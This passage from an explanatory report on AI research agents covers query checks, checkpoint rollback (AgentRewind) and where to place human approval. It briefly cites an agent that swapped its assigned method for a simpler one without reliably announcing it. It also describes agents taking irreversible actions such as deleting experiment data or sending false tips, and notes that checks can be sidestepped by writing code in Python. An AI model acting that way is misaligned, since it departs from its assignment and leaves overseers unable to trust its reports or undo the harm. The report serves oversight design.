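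RADAR was also faster, averaging 89 seconds per task on the benchmark KramaBench, compared with 307 for DS-STAR. It still led on KramaBench with a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scoring 0.738 against 0.610 for the next best system.

The checks explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers switched off the checks, along with the associated feedback and repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they kept the checks but stopped showing the agent extracts from the data at the start, silent errors rose to 409. Showing an agent what its data contain therefore seems to help at least as much as checking its queries, which is consistent with the benefit of dataset cards in the Eurostat benchmark.

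RADAR helped most with faulty transformations, such as the 25-row table. These fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, while errors in the choice of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A rule that compares queries with data can't detect that a query asks for the wrong year, because the query can still match the data perfectly.

These results support structured operations, but they don't show that banning general code would help, because RADAR's agent could still use the command line and Python. The checks apply only to certain kinds of SQL query, so an agent that wrote the "United States" filter in Python would avoid the check on country names and could still report zero.

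### Undoing an agent's work

Agents need fewer limits if people or the agents themselves can reverse their mistakes. The system that Zhuang and colleagues built, also called AgentRewind, works as follows:

1. Each time the model makes a decision, the harness saves a checkpoint of its context and of the files in its working folder.
2. When the agent gets stuck, it can request a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each.
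3. It chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The harness restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

The test used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run ended when the agent met all the requirements or failed the same one five times in a row.

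| What the agent did after a failure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Started again with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Could return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why returning to an earlier step can work better than continuing after a mistake or starting over. The agent had to repair a software library and list a set of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged ones unchanged. It ran the listing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Agents that started over got the originals back but lost their repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the listing, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

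The harness has to restore the files and context together. When it restored only the context, GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9%, lower than with no rollback. In the hospital task, restoring only the context could return the agent to a point before it had converted the temperatures but leave the Celsius file in place, so the agent would convert the file again.

The benefit was smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks out of 89. The 82 engineering tasks often involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, so rollback probably helps more on them.

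The agents in this test knew they had failed because a program checked each submission, but research often lacks such a check. An agent that returns to an earlier state may also keep a wrong explanation, because the harness deliberately preserves its notes on failed attempts. Restoring an earlier state also can't fix a plan that was already wrong at that point.

AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, and it skips some of those, such as Git's own records and files with passwords. It can't reverse network requests or changes on other services. If the agent has emailed a false finding to a colleague, the colleague still has the email. If the agent has published a file, deleting it won't remove copies that other people downloaded.

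Going back doesn't resend the email, because the harness restores earlier steps from its log without repeating them. But the restored context predates the email, so unless the agent's note mentions it, the agent no longer knows that the email exists and may send another.

### Where to put human approval

Suppose the health agency's project involves 2,000 commands, 40 stored findings and five new lines of research. At 20 seconds each, approving every command takes about 11 hours. If the agency instead spends that time reviewing the findings and new lines of research, it has nearly 15 minutes for each.

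In fifteen minutes, a reviewer can read a short script, check how many hospitals it used and compare the result with a known value. A reviewer with only twenty seconds can notice that a command deletes a folder but will rarely notice a wrong country name, because the command looks normal and the error is visible only in the data.

Approval of findings comes too late for some kinds of harm, however. By the time the agent proposes a finding, it may already have deleted the only copy of an experiment or sent the police a false tip. The agency would therefore need another approval before any action that it can't reverse:

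| When a person decides | What they can judge well | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before every command | Obviously dangerous commands | Errors that depend on the data |
| Before an irreversible action | The recipient, the content and the cost | Wrong results inside the sandbox |
| Before the agent stores a finding | The code and evidence behind the finding | Damage the agent has already done |
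| Before a new line of research | Whether the question is worth the time and rests on checked findings | Mistakes in later experiments |

The harness can't reliably identify irreversible actions by reading commands, because a command that starts a script doesn't show whether the script sends an email. So the sandbox has to block outside connections, and the agent has to send emails through a separate tool that waits for approval. The agent can still run any code inside the sandbox. Approval of findings likewise works only if the agent's code can't write to the memory that later sessions load.

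OpenAI has proposed a similar kind of approval for its own research. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Continuing such a run is a much larger decision than whether an agent should study air pollution next, but in both cases someone has to present evidence before the next expensive stage begins.

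An agent may also start a new line of research without recognising it as one. In Trehan and Chopra's study, an agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one because it treated slow training as a bug. A harness that relied on the agent to announce a change of direction would probably not have triggered a review. Fixed review points avoid this problem, and *DiscoveryAgent* already has natural ones between rounds, when a scientist can choose the next hypothesis. The reviewer can then compare the code that ran with the original plan, regardless of how the agent described the change.
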